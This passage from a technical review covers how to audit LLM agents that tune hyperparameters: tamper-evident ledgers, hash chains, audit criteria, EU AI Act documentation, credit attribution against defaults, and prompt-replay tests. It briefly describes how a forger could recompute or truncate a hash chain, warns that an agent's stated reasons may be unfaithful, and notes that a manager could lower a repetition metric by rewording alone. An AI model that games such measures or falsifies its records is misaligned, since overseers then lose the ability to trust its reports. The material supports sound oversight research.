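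The same fault affected a larger experiment of 225 trials on the detector task. Wong reran all of it from a verified starting point, and the first-trial hashes matched in all 15 runs. The average best AUC was 0.899 without memory, 0.939 with a summary and 0.941 with reasons added. Since all runs started between 0.886 and 0.890, the advantage of memory is credible for this task and this manager, though there were only five runs of each kind.

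The rerun also exposed a gap in the protection. Wong disclosed that the scripts that launched it deleted the old ledgers. The ledgers were "append-only" in the sense that the control plane only added to them, but programs outside the control plane, including these scripts, could still delete the files. The new runs reused the old names, and each trial ID in the ledgers consists of the run's name and a number, so the new trials would have received the same provenance identifiers as the deleted ones.

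### Settings that did nothing

The three small experiments had another fault, which no hash could reveal. The manager could edit five settings in the training script, but the edits had no effect, because the detector task ran in a fast mode that took those values from outside the script to save time. The settings were the batch size, the number of epochs, the length of each signal trace, and the numbers of signal and noise examples.

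In the first experiment, the manager with reasons kept trying to change the batch size and finished at its starting score of 0.7747. In the third, the manager with reasons kept trying to change the trace length and also made no progress. The control plane's check for empty edits only tests whether the file has changed, and it had. So the ledger accurately recorded a permitted edit, a completed run and a score that was no better. A reader would naturally take the entry as evidence that the new batch size did not help, but the network never trained with it.

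To fix this, the training program can report the values it used, and the ledger can store them next to the values the agent requested. Without that report, an auditor cannot be sure what a_t was, even if the code carefully recorded the agent's request. If the requested and used values differed, a stated reason that cites the trial, such as "larger batches did not help earlier", could match the ledger and still be wrong about training.

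The ignored settings also distorted the measure of repetition. Managers that kept making useless edits received high repetition rates, so the comparison partly reflects the fast mode rather than the memory. Another weakness is that the measure depends on text the manager writes. The detector flags proposals whose short summaries share enough words, and the definition excuses a repeat if the reason refers to the earlier rejection. A manager could therefore lower its rate by changing its wording without changing its choices.

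### Accepted for a known reason, proposed for an unknown one

The rule for keeping a change is a few lines of code:

keep a_t if y_t > best score so far; otherwise discard it

(For tasks where a lower score is better, the comparison is reversed.) This comparison fully explains why each proposal was accepted or discarded. The control plane discarded the dropout proposal because its score of 0.7738 was below 0.7747, and anyone with the ledger can repeat the check. The manager takes no part in the decision, so it cannot argue for accepting a trial that fails the comparison.

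The rule does not explain why the manager proposed dropout. On that point the ledger holds the same evidence as an ordinary conversation log, with better assurance that nobody has altered it.

A change can be kept without improving the network. Training the untuned network with five random seeds gave AUCs from 0.771 to 0.811, with a mean of 0.785. The 20-trial run raised the best score from 0.7747 to 0.7827, which is still below that mean. Wong therefore treats the gain as a sign that the loop works, not as an improvement to the network. The rule for keeping changes has no margin for chance, so a lucky seed can get a useless change accepted, and the recorded reason for accepting it will still be correct.

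### Five conditions for an audit

The faults in these experiments are of different kinds: a missing entry, a deleted file, a setting that never took effect. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, offer a way to sort them. They ask what must be true of any agent system, whether it tunes models or sends emails, before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on what it did. They arrive at five conditions, shown here with examples from tuning:

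| Condition | Auditor's question | Example from tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Does the record give the values used in training, or only that a trial ran? |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Does it include rejected proposals, retries and restarts? |
| Policy checkability | Did the system follow the rules? | Can an auditor tell whether the agent edited only permitted files? |
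| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Did the language model, a default or an operator set this value? |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Could someone have changed a score afterwards? |

Each condition has its own measures. For the first condition, Nian and colleagues calculate the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of necessary details recorded for each action. A log that notes every training run but omits the learning rates would score perfectly on actions and badly on details.

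They allow three verdicts on a rule: the system complied, the system violated it, or the record is insufficient to tell. They prove that if a rule depends on a detail missing from every relevant entry, logging more of the other details cannot make the rule checkable. Suppose a company forbids its agents to choose configurations by their test scores. If the log records "accuracy" without identifying the data used to measure it, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent obeyed, however many entries the log contains.

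The framework barely addresses stated reasons. Nian and colleagues considered adding interpretability as a condition but concluded that the first condition, with its measure of surviving details, largely covers it. This is inadequate for a tuning agent, because a system could store every field, including r_t, and meet all five conditions while every stated reason was unfaithful. It may be adequate for an agent that sends an email, where the main concern is what it sent and who approved it.

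Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a tool that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs and writes a signed record, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. The delay exceeded about 23 milliseconds in 1% of calls. A trial in the language-model task above takes around six minutes, so even hundreds of these checks would hardly slow it down. These figures do not include the resources needed to store prompts and training output, or the time an auditor spends reading them.

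Members of the same research group built Aegis, and they say that independent replication would strengthen their case. They have not yet done a complete audit that measures all five conditions on one system. Wong has not tested whether such ledgers help auditors either, but suggests an experiment to see whether people who have them find planted errors faster. For now, the evidence indicates that keeping good records is feasible and adds little overhead, while the claim that they improve audits is supported only by argument.

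### What a hash chain protects

Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of records on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the system only allows additions. At the third, a chain of hashes links the entries. At the fourth, the system also signs the entries with a secret key, so that outsiders can verify them without trusting the system's owner. The main fields of the ledgers described above include hashes of edits and files, but no hash that links one record to the next.

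In a chain, each record's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it (written here with a small h, unlike the history H_t):

h_t = Hash(h_t−1, record_t)

If someone later changes the score in record 12 from 0.77 to 0.79, the h_12 that an auditor recomputes from the altered record will not match the stored value. Each later value depends on the one before it, so the recomputed values will also differ from the stored ones through the end of the ledger. Deleting or reordering records in the middle has the same effect.

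A forger who controls the whole file can get around this by recomputing every hash from record 12 onwards. The chain is therefore useful only if someone else holds a copy of a later hash, or if the system signs the records with a key the forger doesn't have. The outside copy also guards against a forger who simply cuts off the last few records, which leaves a shorter chain with no mismatches.

No version of the chain can show whether record_t was true when the code wrote it. If the ledger records that a network trained with a batch size of 128, but the fast mode ignored that value, the chain will preserve the misleading entry like any other. It will also preserve a misread score. On the detector task, the code that reads the training output sometimes finds both an AUC and a figure in bits per byte. It then ignores the printed AUC and stores one minus the bits-per-byte figure as the AUC. If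 the bits-per-byte figure were wrong, a wrong score would enter the ledger with a valid hash. A signature would add only evidence that this system wrote the entry.

Nian and colleagues point out that signing a record cannot certify that nobody changed it before it was signed. The experiments above ran between 9 and 22 May 2026, and an archive of the ledgers went into a public code repository on 25 May. The released files are byte-for-byte identical to that archive and come with a list of their hashes. This gives good protection from 25 May onwards but no evidence about the days before, when the rerun scripts deleted the earlier ledgers.

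### What European law requires

For some models, documentation of this kind will be a legal duty. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system has to draw up technical documentation before putting the system on the market and keep it up to date, as the European Commission's *Article 11* page sets out. The minimum contents, listed on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, include three items that bear on tuning:

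- the methods and steps of development, including any use of third-party tools
- the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made"
- the validation and testing procedures, with test logs and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed

The annex does not mention hyperparameters or language-model agents. A tuning agent bought from another company would plausibly count as a third-party tool. It is less clear whether a learning rate is a "key design choice", and the answer probably depends on how much it affects the system's accuracy or its treatment of different groups. Official standards may eventually help, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. The rest were still in development.

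The annex asks the provider for a rationale. The provider can write that it tried 50 configurations and chose the one with the highest validation score, and a ledger would support every part of that statement. This rationale is better supported than the agent's own. If the provider repeats the agent's stated reason, for example that lowering the learning rate would reduce overfitting, it vouches for a claim about training, and perhaps about the agent, that nobody has tested.

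Most tuned models fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan, and serving as a safety component in transport or robot-assisted surgery. A research model that labels small images would not normally qualify as high-risk, whether a person or an agent tuned it.

The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. It lets small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, give the same information on a simplified form. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design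 later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

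## What trial results show about who or what deserves the credit

A log can prove that a run reached a certain score, but the agent may not deserve all the credit. Part of the score may be due to the person who wrote the starting configuration, a classical optimiser that shares the work, or a programmer who fixed a bug halfway through. Readers are likely to credit the agent because its reasons fill the log. Researchers have tried to divide the credit by repeating searches with one contributor removed and by analysing the scores already in the log.

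### A strong first trial that no model proposed

Developers often say that a language model gives tuning a head start because it was trained on so much text about which settings usually work. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues tested this in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (June 2026) on eight standard tabular datasets, with five random seeds for each.

The tuning agent's code first evaluated a default seed, a fixed configuration, before the language model proposed any others. The seed was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, in this case 100. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, then received the dataset description, the best configuration so far and the earlier attempts, and proposed one configuration at a time with a short reason. The search scored each configuration by cross-validation accuracy, for which the code trained on two-thirds of the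 training data and tested on the other third, repeating this so that each third served once as the test set. The winning configuration was then tested on held-out data that the search had not used.

The average best cross-validation accuracy, in per cent, developed as follows:

| Evaluations so far | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default seed alone | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
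| Agent with Claude Haiku | 88.7 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.1 | – |
| Random search | 83.7 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| TPE | 86.7 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| Gaussian-process Bayesian optimisation | 86.3 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 89.3 | 89.9 |

After one evaluation, the agent is five points ahead of random search, but the model has not been called yet. The lead therefore can't come from the model's knowledge, though someone comparing the two logs could easily think it does. When Rodrigues and colleagues swapped in six other models, from five providers in all, the first score stayed the same to within 0.01 points.

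Haiku's own proposals raised cross-validation accuracy by 0.40 points over the default (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.62). On held-out data the difference was −0.01 points (−0.22 to 0.19), so the gain did not carry over to new examples.

### Giving random search the same start

A fair comparison also gives the classical method the default configuration. For random search this control is exact, because adding the default changes none of the draws, and the seeded result is the better of the default and the best draw so far. Rodrigues and colleagues found that the agent led seeded random search by 0.20 points after two evaluations, had no measurable lead by five, and was 0.37 points behind by twelve.

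The control is only approximate for TPE. In a real seeded run, TPE would place the default in its better or worse group, which would change its later proposals. The researchers instead left the proposals unchanged and used the default's score as the minimum for TPE's results. Under this approximate control, the agent was 0.60 points behind TPE after twelve evaluations.

Most of these datasets leave little for any optimiser to gain. The exception is vehicle, a four-class dataset on which 40 random draws led to 82.4% accuracy on held-out data, while the agent reached 73.3% and the default 73.5%. The agent's best cross-validation score was 76.1% after 12 evaluations and had not improved after 40. Rodrigues and colleagues think the model kept proposing reasonable configurations close to its prior assumptions. Without this dataset, TPE's average advantage over the agent on held-out data falls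 from 1.18 points to 0.20, which is not statistically significant.

Two of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max, beat the default on the vehicle dataset, both reaching 82.0% held-out accuracy. The other five, including GPT-5-chat, stayed between 73% and 75%. The finding that the model adds nothing on held-out data therefore applies to Haiku but not to Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's cross-validation average after 12 proposals was 89.9%, 1.2 points above the default and about 0.4 above what the reported figures imply for seeded random search. That lead probably comes from vehicle alone, since all seven models tie in held-out accuracy on the other datasets.

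An auditor can apply the same control to an existing log with almost no extra work. If the log identifies the default configuration, the auditor can subtract its score from the final score and credit the agent with at most the difference.

### Nine methods with 24 hours each

Ferreira and colleagues, whose tuning loop for a small language model was an earlier example, published their comparison in March 2026. They gave each of nine methods 24 hours of training time and repeated each run with three seeds. The language-model methods in this table used Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters. Every method started from a configuration that scored about 0.991, where lower is better.

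| Method | Mean best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with a language model) | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| SMAC (random-forest predictions) | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent that edits the training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, as in its original paper | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 | 61% |
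| Agent limited to the 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 | 1% |

In the last row, a default again deserves the credit. The agent rarely ran out of memory because it barely changed the configuration. Its average step between trials was about 1/24 the size of random search's, and after 24 hours it had improved on the starting configuration by less than 0.001.

LLAMBO uses a language model inside Bayesian optimisation to predict how candidate configurations will score. Ferreira and colleagues write that both the original version and the Optuna version saw the full trial history, yet ran out of memory about as often as random search. They take this as a sign that language models of this size lose track of what has failed. According to their appendix, however, the Optuna version hides failed trials from the language model and picks categorical settings at random, so its 61% out-of-memory rate cannot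 show that the model ignored failures. The original version does show failed trials to the model, so its 48% rate is better evidence, though it is also somewhat below random search's 56%. An auditor who relied on the main text would have blamed the model for overlooking information that the Optuna version's code never gave it.

Stronger models did better when they could edit the code. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770, compared with 0.9768 for TPE. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 0.0027, it is fairer to call this a tie, though the researchers describe Opus as falling short.

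### Centaur and trial 136

In Centaur, the hybrid described earlier, CMA-ES proposes a configuration even on the 30% of trials that go to the language model. The language model receives that proposal and may replace it, and the 27-billion-parameter model replaced it every time. CMA-ES then updates from the result, regardless of which one chose the configuration.

Ferreira and colleagues describe one replacement in detail. In trial 136 of one run, the model changed four settings:

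| Setting | CMA-ES proposal | Model's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | LLLL (full attention in every layer) | SSSS (short-range in every layer) |
| Batch size per device | 61 | 64 |
| Total batch size | 133,143 | 131,072 |
| Learning rate for scalar parameters | 0.208 | 0.3 |

The trial scored 0.9837, the best in that run so far. According to the paper, short-range attention saves memory at this depth, powers of two suit the hardware, and the new learning rate is closer to those of other good configurations.

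These reasons come from the researchers, and the paper quotes none from the model. Centaur's prompt restricts the model's response to a list of hyperparameter names and values, with no explanation, and thinking mode was off, so there was no reasoning trace either. The researchers' reasons are plausible, but the model might equally have written 64 and 131,072 because those numbers are common in published training code.

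It is also unclear how much the replacement helped. Centaur trained only the model's version, so nobody knows what the CMA-ES proposal would have scored. The model also made all four changes at once, so their individual effects can't be separated.

Over the whole run, the model chose 88 of 275 trials and produced 6 of the 24 improvements. Ferreira and colleagues see this as confirmation that the model contributes something CMA-ES lacks. However, only 7% of the model's trials produced an improvement, compared with 10% for CMA-ES. Neither rate isolates one method's contribution, because CMA-ES learned from the model's trials and the model was given the state of CMA-ES.

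Comparing whole systems is more informative. Centaur averaged 0.9763 and CMA-ES alone 0.9785 (lower is better), and Centaur's results varied much less between seeds. With Opus 4.6, Centaur averaged 0.9739, the best in the study. But when the 27-billion-parameter model controlled 80% of trials instead of 30%, the score worsened to 0.9902. The language model seems to help by occasionally proposing something different. Replacing its choices with random changes of the same size could show whether its knowledge matters or any sensible disturbance would work as well.

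### Later benchmarks with a shared start

Two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 are more favourable to language models, and neither gives the benefit of a good default only to the agent.

In AgentHPOBench, from July 2026, Huai and colleagues took 30 tasks from recent research code. After the shared baseline run, every method gets five further trials, each with about a tenth of the normal training. The score for a task is

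(final result − baseline) / (published reference result − baseline),

cut off at −1 and 1. A method that merely matches the baseline gets zero, so the default earns nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.305. The best classical method, a variant of BOHB, managed 0.018, and TPE fell below the baseline at −0.113.

Part of this gap comes from the benchmark's rules, which score the fifth trial rather than the best of the five. An agent can treat its last trial as a final answer, while random search makes another random draw, and any better configuration it found earlier doesn't count. Five trials also give TPE very little to learn from. The agents received training logs, extra metrics and a task description, while the classical methods received only configurations and scores. Huai and colleagues also ran each commercial model only once. Still, Sonnet's final configuration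 beat the baseline on 23 of 30 tasks, which is hard to attribute to the scoring rule.

The surrounding software also deserves some of the credit. When Huai and colleagues ran the same Sonnet model through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool, its average fell from 0.407 to 0.332.

*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a broader comparison. In black-box optimisation (BBO), the optimiser can measure a configuration's score but has no formula for it. All methods receive the same initial observations and number of evaluations, and the agents can also write and run code before each proposal. Each method's overall score gives 70% weight to the best result so far, averaged over the whole run, and 30% to the final best result, so it rewards early progress.

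On the hyperparameter tasks, an agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.554. The same model scored 0.519 when it had to propose configurations directly, without code. Gaussian-process optimisation scored 0.432, TPE 0.344 and random search 0.273. Chen and colleagues then tried seven models on one of these tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 0.617, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.616, and four of the seven beat the Gaussian-process reference of 0.585.

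Chen and colleagues also tested when in a search the model contributes. On tasks from several fields, they let an agent make the early proposals and then passed its trials to TuRBO, a Bayesian optimiser that concentrates on a promising region. This combination scored 0.570, almost the same as using the agent throughout (0.569), while TuRBO from its ordinary start scored 0.475. The agent's early trials therefore improved the result, but its later ones were no better than the optimiser's. The agent also benefited from knowing what the variables meant. On six real-world tasks, it averaged 0.595 with meaningful variable names and 0.465 when the researchers hid them.

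Credit is harder to assign when agents can write code. In one chip-design task, the agent fitted a linear model to its earlier results and used it to construct the next layout. If the log includes that program, an auditor can rerun it, much as they could rerun TPE, and only the agent's decision to write and trust the program remains unexplained.

These results contradict any general claim that language models add nothing to tuning. The agents in the October benchmark are newer and better equipped than Haiku in June or Qwen3.5 in March, and they took the lead from a shared starting point. The benchmark provides weaker evidence about long searches, where classical methods gained most in the earlier studies.

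### Variance decomposition

All of these comparisons require new runs. An auditor who has only a finished log can still ask which hyperparameters made a difference to the scores. The usual tool is functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, which *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) describes as standard in AutoML. It divides the variance V of the scores among the hyperparameters and their combinations:

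V = V₁ + V₂ + … + V₁,₂ + …

V₁ is the variance due to the first hyperparameter alone, and V₁,₂ is the extra variance that arises because the effect of the first depends on the second. *Quantifying Individual and Joint Module Impact in Modular Optimization Frameworks* (2024) gives the general form, with one term for every subset.

Suppose that four trials gave these accuracies:

| | Small batch | Large batch | Average |
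|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.01 | 90 | 86 | 88 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Average | 85 | 83 | 84 |

The four scores differ from the overall average of 84 by 6, 2, −4 and −4. The mean of the squared differences is the total variance, 18. The two learning-rate averages are each 4 away from 84, so the learning rate contributes 4² = 16. The two batch-size averages are each 1 away, so batch size contributes 1. The remaining 1 comes from the interaction, because batch size affects the score only at the low learning rate. The learning rate accounts for 16/18, or 89%, of the variance.

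Real logs do not form neat grids. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) explains that the method handles this by fitting a random forest to the configurations and scores, then decomposing the variance of the forest's predictions over the whole search space. The forest is a surrogate, a model that estimates scores with less computation than real training, and its predictions are guesses in regions where the agent tried nothing.

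How important a hyperparameter appears also depends on the region of the search space under study. If the agent in the example had tried only the learning rate of 0.01, the scores would have been 90 and 86, and batch size would have accounted for all of the variance. An agent that settles early on a good learning rate can therefore make the most important hyperparameter look irrelevant. *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019) recommends analyzing only the best configurations to learn what matters among them. This is a different question from what matters across the whole space, and often a more practical one.

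### What 94% of the variance means

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, used a variance analysis to test whether agents had really explored different architectures or had only tuned hyperparameters. Over 27 days, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed networks that detect collisions in dashcam videos, and the system completed 10,469 experiments. Differences between architectures accounted for 94% of the variance in scores, and differences among runs with the same architecture accounted for the other 6%. Li concluded that the agents perform genuine architecture search.

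The 94% comes from 838 runs in 12 groups, all completed after a series of bug fixes. The share was 79% across 1,299 runs from the whole period, and 50% when Li took ten runs from each group so that large groups no longer dominated. Most of the effect comes from the choice of the pretrained network that turns video frames into features. Among runs that used V-JEPA 2, the best of these networks, the next architectural choice explained only 3.5%.

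Even if the 94% figure were reliable, it would not support the conclusion about agents. In Li's second experiment, on another collision dataset, architecture explained 75% of the variance across 31 randomly generated configurations. The share of variance measures how strongly architecture affects scores on such tasks, not whether whoever chose the architectures searched intelligently.

Evidence about who chose each experiment is much weaker, because a change in logging during the project left 78% of the experiments without a reliable record of which agent proposed them. Automatic sweeps, which try a range of values around a promising configuration, made up 7.6% of all experiments but 13% of the top 100, including the second-best result. Three bugs also made about 8,975 experiments run with the wrong settings, much like the ignored settings in the ledger experiments described earlier. The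 best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925 as people fixed the faults, and Li attributes most of the progress over the full project to those fixes.

Li compares the agents directly with random search, and after 50 experiments the agents lead by 0.985 to 0.965. This would be better evidence, but both figures are above 0.925, which the paper reports as its best overall result, so they are hard to interpret.

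An experiment can show where an improvement came from more convincingly than an analysis of old scores. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, ran one agent that could change anything in the training script and another that could change only hyperparameters, and compared both with the untouched default. On English text, the default scored 1.153 bits per byte, the restricted agent 1.147 and the full agent 1.123. Tuning hyperparameters therefore accounted for 19% of the improvement, and the freedom to change the architecture accounted for 81%. On SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, the restricted agent beat the full one, so the freedom to change the architecture made results worse.

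Each average rests on only three to five runs, and each training run lasted five minutes. On the molecule data, the ranking after five minutes agreed only moderately with the ranking after two hours. But Wijaya fixed in advance what each agent was allowed to change, so the difference between the agents' averages has a clear interpretation, which Li's percentages lack.

### SHAP values in the prompt

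Variance decomposition describes a whole set of trials. SHAP, a method for explaining a trained model's predictions, can analyze a single configuration if the model predicts scores from hyperparameters. It gives each setting a share of the gap between that configuration's predicted score and the average prediction.

In the example above, the first configuration scored 90, which is 6 points above the average of 84. Knowing only that the learning rate is 0.01 raises the expected score from 84 to 88, a gain of 4. If the small batch is already known, the same information raises it from 85 to 90, a gain of 5. SHAP averages these two gains and credits the learning rate with 4.5 points, which leaves 1.5 for batch size.

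In *MetaLLMiX*, Bal-Ghaoui and Tiouti (2025) train a predictor on past experiments with medical images and calculate SHAP values for it. They put a summary of these values in a language model's prompt, along with the eight most similar past experiments. The language model then recommends one configuration and explains it, without any trials on the new dataset.

For a set of brain scans from Alzheimer's patients and others, the summary favoured two networks, EfficientNetB0 and ResNet50, and warned against NASNetMobile and Xception. Bal-Ghaoui and Tiouti write that this "directly influenced" the language models, and that the models consistently chose the favoured pair. But in their results, only five of the nine language models chose either of these, four picking ResNet50 and one EfficientNetB0. The other four chose EfficientNetB5, which the quoted summary does not mention, and one of them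 got the best accuracy, 92%. None chose NASNetMobile or Xception, which fits the claim, but the past experiments in the prompt could also have steered the models away from them. The researchers would need to remove or reverse the summary to show that it made the difference.

Another language model graded the explanations, mostly for format, completeness and fit with the supplied information. On a set of chest scans, one explanation received full marks even though the configuration it explained reached 70% accuracy and the best configuration reached 92%.

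### Counterfactual queries

A user may care more about what to change than about which settings mattered. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) criticizes functional ANOVA because it "merely attributes variance" and does not guide tuning. With a counterfactual query, the user starts from one configuration and asks how to change it to reach a target score.

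Manai, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual User Guidance for Improving Transparent Hyperparameter Tuning*, built such a system from logs of 4,421 to 11,077 trials per dataset. They trained a surrogate on each log and used the search tools DiCE and CFNOW to find altered configurations that the surrogate predicted would reach the target. They then trained real models to check those predictions. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

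| Dataset and tool | Score the surrogate predicted | Score after real training |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, DiCE | 0.719 | 0.721 |
| Bank Marketing, DiCE | 0.670 | 0.864 |
| Bank Marketing, CFNOW | 0.574 | 0.386 |
| Breast Cancer, DiCE | 0.456 | 0.895 |
| Breast Cancer, CFNOW | 0.497 | 0.000 |

The Adult Income prediction was nearly perfect. On Breast Cancer, one tool's suggestions did far better than predicted and the other's failed completely. Manai and colleagues attribute these errors to the logs, in which most trials had scored near the maximum or near zero, partly because TPE concentrates on good configurations. Only Adult Income had a wide spread of scores. Querying a tuning agent's log in this way has the same problem, because the agent will have left large parts of the search space untried. Answers about those parts need to be checked by training models.

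### Why these methods cannot explain a choice

Variance decomposition, SHAP and counterfactual queries, when applied to a log, use only the pairs of configurations and scores, (a_t, y_t). They do not use the prompt, the agent's reasons or the order of the trials, so shuffling the log would not change the results. They count the result of trial 50 as much as any earlier result, even though the agent could not have known it when choosing the learning rate for trial 3.

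The word "counterfactual" can mislead, because Manai and colleagues ask how the score would change if the learning rate were different. To explain the agent's choice, a researcher would have to change what the agent saw and see whether its choice changes, which no analysis of a finished log can do.

The methods can still test part of a stated reason. If an agent writes in trial 20 that the learning rate has mattered most so far, an auditor can check this by decomposing the variance of the first 19 trials. If the statement is correct, the agent could have chosen for that reason, but this doesn't show that it did. Huai and colleagues tested whether one agent used its trial results by withholding them. Its average score fell, which is evidence that it had been using them.

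## Changing the agent's inputs to find what its choice depends on

An auditor can use an input intervention to test whether an unstable trial 11 led the agent to lower its learning rate from 0.04 to 0.02 in trial 12. The auditor edits the prompt so that trial 11 looks stable, then asks the model to propose trial 12 again. This requires only the access that any paying customer of a hosted model has, and no new training runs, because the auditor only needs to see the model's proposal.

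### Replaying one decision

A replay has four steps:

1. The auditor rebuilds the exact prompt that the model received before the logged choice.
2. The auditor sends this prompt unchanged several times and records the proposals.
3. The auditor changes one thing in the prompt, together with any summary that depends on it (such as the best score so far), and again sends it several times.
4. The auditor compares the two sets of proposals.

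Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, give a reason to intervene on the prompt. CMA-ES updates its own state after each result, but a language model's weights stay fixed during a search, so it can get information about its earlier trials only from the prompt. An auditor who rebuilds the whole prompt, including any tool output, therefore has all the information the model had about the run.

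The second step still matters even though the log already contains one answer to the unchanged prompt. Answers to the same prompt can vary a great deal, and one answer doesn't show how much.

### Ten answers to the same question

Naphade, Bansal and Pareek (2025), in *Small LLMs with Expert Blocks Are Good Enough for Hyperparamter Tuning*, gave several small language models the same prompt ten times each, showing them a set of training results and asking for the best learning rate. The smallest models gave widely scattered answers, some so far off topic that the researchers could not extract a learning rate. Larger models gave only a few different values.

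For these small models, a single replay would be useless. If the auditor smoothed out trial 11 and the model proposed 0.005 instead of 0.02, it might have proposed 0.005 even without the change.

Larger models vary too. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of a model's tool calls and 0.69 for the arguments it passed to the tools. The final written answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

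In these tasks, runs with inconsistent arguments failed about as often as others. Yagubyan explains that many of the differences were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. Differences in arguments matter more in tuning, because a tuning agent calls the same tool in every trial and its whole decision lies in the arguments, where 0.02 and 0.005 are different experiments. The variation in wording also suggests that the stated reason in a log is one of many the model could have written alongside the same configuration.

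### A distance between two configurations

An auditor can compare proposals by eye when there is only one hyperparameter, but a single number for how far apart two configurations are helps when there are a dozen, some numeric and some categorical. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) built such an action distance in *Prior or Feedback?* and used it to test a tuning agent.

The agent, which runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tunes the further training of a neural network that predicts how a physical quantity moves and spreads along a line. The network has learned one regime, such as slow transport, and must adapt to another, such as fast transport. The agent has 20 trials, and the score is a prediction error, so lower is better. Before each trial, the language model receives a description of the equation, the earlier configurations with their scores, and diagnostics such as loss curves. It then writes three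 configurations, and the code trains with the one closest to the other two, which already removes some of the randomness.

A configuration has 12 settings. Four are categorical: the optimiser that updates the weights, the learning-rate schedule, the data loss (the formula for the training error) and the rollout length, which is how many successive predictions the training error covers. Eight are numeric: the base learning rate, four multipliers that adjust it for different parts of the network, the weight decay, and the weights of two penalties based on physics. The distance between configurations a and a′ is

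d(a, a′) = (1/12) × (sum of |ā_j − ā′_j| over the numeric settings + number of categorical settings that differ)

where ā_j is numeric setting j, rescaled so that its permitted range runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose two configurations differ in their data loss, and the second has twice the learning rate of the first. The rescaling is logarithmic, and learning rates may lie between 0.00001 and 0.01, a range of three orders of magnitude. Doubling the learning rate covers log₁₀ 2 = 0.301 orders of magnitude, or 0.301/3 = 0.100 of the range.

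| Setting | First configuration | Second configuration | Contribution to distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss | mean squared error | relative error | 1/12 = 0.083 |
| Base learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.100/12 = 0.008 |
| Ten other settings | same | same | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.092 |

The new loss formula adds ten times as much to the distance as the doubled learning rate. Even a thousandfold change in learning rate, the full range allowed, would add only 0.083, the same as switching between Adam and AdamW, two closely related optimisers. Changing the rollout length from 1 to 2 counts the same as changing it from 1 to 8. The distance is a valid measure of how much of the form the agent filled in differently, but a poor measure of how differently the network would train.

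### Permuted scores

Chan and Mora Jimenez first tested whether the agent's choices depend on its results. They shuffled the scores among the configurations in a logged history, so that a configuration that had scored 0.0129 might appear with another's score of 0.0350. The prompt still contained the same configurations and scores, but most of the pairings were false.

A model might react to any edit, even one that doesn't change the meaning. As a control, the researchers kept each score with its own configuration but rewrote the scores in scientific notation, so 0.0129 became 1.29e-2. This changed more characters in the prompt than the shuffling did, but kept the information the same.

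They replayed decisions from 18 searches (traces), with three random seeds for each of six combinations of an old and a new regime (cells). From each trace they picked one early, one middle and one late decision and replayed each five times per condition, for a total of 270 replays per condition. For each replay they measured the distance between the new proposal and the configuration in the log.

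Permuted scores moved the proposals further from the log than rewritten scores did, by a median of 0.085 (95% interval 0.073 to 0.108), or roughly one categorical change. The median difference was positive in all 18 traces and all six cells. Rewritten scores moved the proposals no further than an unchanged prompt did.

If permuting the scores made no difference, each cell's effect would be as likely to be negative as positive, and all six would be positive with probability (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 0.016, which is the p-value. With six cells, this test cannot give a smaller p-value, however large the effect. Replays of the same decision are not independent evidence, so treating the 270 replays as separate observations would have made the p-value misleadingly small.

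The reaction differed a lot between settings. The table gives the share of replays in which a categorical setting differed from the log:

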